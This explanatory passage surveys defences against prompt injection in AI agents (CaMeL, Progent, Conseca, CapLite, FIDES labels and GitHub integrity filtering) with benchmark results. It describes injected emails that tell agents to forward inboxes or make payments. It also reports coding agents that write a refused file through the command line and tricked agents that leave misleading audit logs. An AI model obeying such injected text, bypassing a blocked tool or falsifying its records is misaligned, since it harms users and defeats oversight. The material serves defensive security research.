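The current software also has a known gap in how it labels values as trusted. Suppose a program sets a payment's status to "normal" and changes it to "urgent" only if an email asks for that. If the email doesn't, the interpreter may label "normal" as trusted, even though the value depended on the email. An attacker might be able to exploit the mislabelling.

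CaMeL makes agents less useful. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks from a different benchmark, AssetOpsBench, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points, so the restrictions seem to affect better planners less.

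Most failures happened because the planning model had to commit to a program before it saw any data. If the printer's invoice referred to a credit note, an ordinary agent could fetch it, but a CaMeL agent could do so only if its program already included that step.

The problem grows with the number of things that can happen during a task. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for operating a computer through its screen averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for AgentDojo tasks.

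CaMeL's policies also check one tool call at a time, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out. A rule such as "pay each invoice only once" depends on earlier calls, so *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal way to write rules about the order of events.

### Rules for each tool call

Progent, a system by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), requires fewer changes to an existing agent. One model still reads everything and chooses the actions, and ordinary software checks each tool call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and the arguments it may receive. For example, a rule might allow payments of up to £5,000 to the account ending 318. The software blocks any call that no rule allows.

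A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's task and can propose changes as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent emails and posting a summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules for those tools. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the Slack rule to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker, but no rule allows the agent to send email.

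Such an email might also persuade the model to propose a rule allowing it. To guard against this, Progent compares each proposal with the current rules. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. The new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change needs approval. A solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can be true together, makes the comparison, so hostile text can't influence the result. The method applies the attenuation rule over the course of one agent's task. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of proposed changes needed approval.

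With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% and largely preserved the agent's usefulness, even though every expansion was approved automatically in the test. When a person reviewed the policies, the rate was zero. Shi and colleagues also tested a coordinator with six specialist agents, where Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that succeeded without it. All seven agents worked for one user and shared one policy, which agents from two companies couldn't normally do.

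*Context is Key for Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system that writes a policy for each task before the agent starts. Its policy model receives the request and any context that the developer has marked as trusted, such as usernames and file names, but not emails from outsiders. If a user asks the agent to answer urgent work emails, the policy might allow messages only from that user, to addresses at work, with "urgent" in the subject line. Each rule comes with a written reason that a person can check.

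In a small trial on Gemini 1.5 Pro, an agent completed an average of 14.0 out of 20 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that banned only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that banned all changes. One email in the trial asked the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities to an employee. Conseca allowed this only when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails, a distinction the policy that banned only deletion couldn't make.

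The three systems differ mainly in what the acting model reads and how the limits can change:

| | CaMeL | Progent | Conseca |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model choosing actions reads | Trusted text only | Everything | Everything |
| Where the limits come from | The program and the developer's policies | A model that reads the task and, later, tool results | A model that reads the task and trusted context |
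| Can the limits widen during a task? | No | Yes, with approval | No |
| Does it track where values came from? | Yes | No | No |

A request such as "do what my manager's email asks" is difficult for all three systems, because the actions the user wants depend on what is in the email. CaMeL can't plan the steps in advance, and Conseca can't predict which actions to allow. Progent can expand its rules after reading the email, but someone then has to decide whether the expansion is legitimate.

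### When the policy is wrong

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent because its guarantees depend on its policies being correct and complete. The paper adds that hostile tool results might lead Progent to loosen its own rules. The solver now catches such changes, but that protects the user only if the person approving them notices what is wrong.

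Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, tested what happens when weaker models write their own protection. They ran several defences on 15 open-weight models, 13 of which had 12 billion parameters or fewer, and used the same model for every role in a defence. They also tested CapLite, their own design:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per task |
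|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

(Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and they largely determine its running cost. The two columns on completed tasks use different mixes of tasks, which is how CaMeL could score higher under attack.)

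Progent's policies let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. They also blocked between 25% and 77% of the changes that agents tried to make under attack, so they were often both too loose and too strict. CaMeL's mistakes, by contrast, mostly made agents less useful. Its programs failed to run in as many as 68% of cases on one model, and it used more than three times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

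These results show that a sound enforcement mechanism can enforce a bad policy. They come from small models with reasoning mode turned off, so they don't contradict Progent's much better results with GPT-4o.

CapLite uses fixed rules, rather than the model, to derive its policy from the tools' schemas. Before reading any tool result, the agent must commit to every change it will make. The software then allows a change only if the user's request states each recipient, amount, destination and object identifier exactly.

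This is secure but inflexible. If the user asks to pay the printer's latest invoice, the request contains no amount or account number, so CapLite has to ask the user to confirm them. The benchmark counted such questions as failures, although a real user could answer them.

CapLite also trusts whoever sends the request. If the purchasing agent copied an account number from the invoice into its request to a payments agent running CapLite, the software would treat the number as if the user had stated it, which would be another instance of boundary laundering. Xu and colleagues tested single agents, so their results don't cover this case.

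### Wrong values in permitted actions

Even a correct policy allows some harmful actions. If an attacker changes the invoice from £4,200 to £4,900, the policy still allows the payment because it is below the employee's £5,000 limit, goes to the right supplier, and takes its amount from an invoice, which is a legitimate source. Preventing the overpayment requires comparing the invoice with another record, such as the original purchase order.

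Progent's scope excludes attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as tricking an agent into preferring one valid product to another. The merchant in the tests on AP2's sample software used this kind of attack by falsely claiming that a cheaper product had been discontinued.

Free text is also hard to restrict. CapLite controls who receives an email but not what its body contains, and a false statement in an agent's answer involves no tool call. CapLite's security score therefore excludes 20 AgentDojo attacks whose only goal was to put a sentence in the agent's final answer.

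False data can also make the correct action impossible. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives an AgentDojo example in which injected text replaced the contents of a bill that the user wanted to pay. A defence could block the attacker's payment, but it couldn't recover the bill's original contents.

### Labels that cross between organisations

CaMeL's record of sources is a form of information-flow control, in which software labels data and restricts where it can go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft applied the method in FIDES, an agent planner that tracks how far to trust each piece of data (its integrity label) and who may read it (its confidentiality label). Anything the agent derives from several sources gets the most restrictive combination of their labels.

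Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example that involves no attacker. Alex asks an agent to handle unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both emails, the people allowed to read its reply are:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The software therefore won't send the reply to Marco without asking Alex. The ServiceNow demonstration lacked this comparison of readers.

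The first label is easiest to assign inside a single platform. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a component called a guard, which labels each item in GitHub's system for running agents on code repositories according to its author and history. Code that a maintainer has merged gets a higher trust level than a stranger's comment. The guard can tell them apart because GitHub records who the maintainers are and what they have merged. But if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the attacker's comments get the maintainer's trust level.

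A company that receives an invoice from the printer's agent has much less information. It can authenticate the agent, but it can't see which sentences came from the printer's accounts and which from an email that the agent summarised. Unless the printer supplies finer labels, the company can only label the message as a whole.

Those finer labels also have to reach the receiving system. Microsoft's prototype puts them in a general-purpose metadata field in MCP, so that software without label support can keep working. Such software ignores the labels, and the receiving system may handle their absence badly. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the company's Agent Framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If a hostile invoice lost its "untrusted" label on the way, this default would make it trusted.

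A label can be false even if it arrives unaltered. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires clients to treat a server's descriptions of its own tools as untrusted unless they trust the server. A server can describe a tool as read-only, sign that description, and still use the tool to delete files.

A receiver can reduce this risk by letting the sender's label lower its trust but never raise it. If t_S is the level the sender claims and t_R is the highest level the receiver allows for that sender, the receiver uses:

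t = min(t_S, t_R)

The printer's agent could then warn that a delivery note came from an unknown source, but it couldn't turn its own invoice into a trusted instruction. The receiver still has to choose t_R, which requires a judgement about the other company.

Confidentiality labels have the opposite problem, because they mainly protect the sender but rely on the recipient to enforce them. If the purchasing agent sends the printer a document marked "accounts staff only", the printer's software has to enforce that restriction. The purchasing company can refuse to send the document, but it can't control what happens to it afterwards. The two companies would also need to agree on who counts as accounts staff.

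Multi-CaMeL leaves these questions open. It assumes a hierarchy in which each agent treats the one above it as its user, and the same interpreter rules apply throughout. The payments agent has no reason to treat an outside supplier as its user, so it should handle the supplier's whole message as data and take its instructions from someone at its own company. Peters-Gill and colleagues don't cover agents that communicate as equals or through shared memory, which they leave to future work.

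A shared standard may help with the format. In March 2026, MCP's contributors were considering five proposals related to tool labels, including a draft by GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity.

### Agents as operating systems

Computer scientists have long had to run programs they don't trust. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that agents now do an operating system's work without its protections. Agents manage files, start processes, load extensions and keep data between sessions. "Ring 0" is a processor's most privileged level, where the core of an operating system runs and ordinary programs can't. In an agent, whatever the model outputs runs by default with all the user's authority, whether the user or a web page prompted it.

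On this view, many attacks on agents are known attacks with new names. Prompt injection resembles an attack in which untrusted input takes control of what a program does next. Memory poisoning is tampering with a store that has no integrity protection. Operating systems have established remedies for such problems, including separate privilege levels and a reference monitor, which checks every access to a protected resource. The monitor must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass and simple enough to verify, and rules written in an agent's prompt meet none of these conditions.

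The researchers compared agents with 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and found that agents had equivalent protection for 11 and lacked 65 altogether. They then tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, three agents that write and run code. When an agent's file tool refused to write a file, the agent could still write it through the command line, because the check covered only the file tool. A reference monitor around the whole process would block that route. All three agents also accepted a forged entry in a saved conversation as a message from the user.

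These tests show whether a boundary exists, not how often attackers get past it. Li and colleagues also identify five problems that operating systems have no ready solution for. One is that the agent writes its own audit log, so an agent that has been tricked can leave a misleading record.

The main objection to the analogy is that an operating system can mark part of memory as data and forbid the processor to run it, but a language model has no such mark. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four general-purpose agents, including OpenClaw, and found that all of them put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context. They conclude that established techniques could fix many of the weaknesses, but that some of the agents' capabilities are insecure by design.

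Li and colleagues accept the point about the model and leave its internal workings out of their comparison. They take it as a reason to put the checks outside the model. CaMeL goes further and gives trusted and untrusted text to separate models, much as an operating system gives programs separate memory. The operating-system analogy is therefore a good guide to limiting damage. It helps less with delegation, because a message from another agent is often supposed to influence what the receiver does, so cooperating agents can't be fully isolated from each other as programs can.

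### What restrictions take away

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent in the Middle*, measured how much protection a restricted interface gives. They gave AI agents three kinds of interface to 12 families of web applications with a total of 44 known vulnerabilities. One exposed the applications' documented operations directly, another offered a tool for each common workflow, and the third accepted a plain-language query, which the service converted into a permitted operation. The attacker was the agent's own user, so the study doesn't measure prompt injection.

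In the main set-up, 91% of the vulnerabilities remained exploitable. The agent's refusals blocked no vulnerabilities in this set-up, and in one case the agent supplied steps that the attacker had left out. What the interface allowed mattered far more than which model was using it. The share of vulnerabilities that remained exploitable ranged from 39% to 95% across the interfaces, while changing the agent moved it by at most 4.5 percentage points.

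Some of the restrictive interfaces also stopped supporting legitimate workflows. An attack and a legitimate task may need the same operation, so removing it blocks both. In an extreme case from Conseca's trial, a ban on all changes prevented every inappropriate action and every useful task.

Companies can restrict each action according to how much harm it could do. A payments agent might read any invoice, pay known suppliers up to a limit, and ask a person before paying a new account. Approval requests should be few enough that people still read them.

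### Whether companies use trust labels

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found eight papers that proposed trust labels, but as of April 2026 none of the 21 production systems they surveyed used them. Of those systems, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval during a task, and 14 let users write policies. The researchers say trust labels are not used because they require users to think about where data came from in a way that doesn't come naturally.

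The count of zero is now out of date, although adoption remains limited. In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES labels as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its software kit for building agents. Microsoft also worked with GitHub to add optional labels to GitHub's MCP server and experimental support to the Copilot command-line agent. In the Copilot agent, the checks cover only selected tools.

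GitHub's integrity filter is closer to everyday use. A maintainer sets a minimum trust level, and the gateway removes any item below that level before it reaches the model, according to GitHub's documentation. Software assigns most of the labels, which avoids much of the burden that the survey describes. Maintainers can also enable an option to raise or lower an item's level with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

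Early users still face labels that spread too widely. In Agent Framework, one untrusted item in the context makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer removes that item or keeps it out of the main model's view. An agent that reads public comments could soon need approval for most of its important actions. GitHub's filter avoids this by hiding low-trust text, but an agent that sorts bug reports from strangers has to read them. GitHub Next acknowledges that its system tracks data from private repositories but doesn't yet stop an agent from leaking it to another repository.
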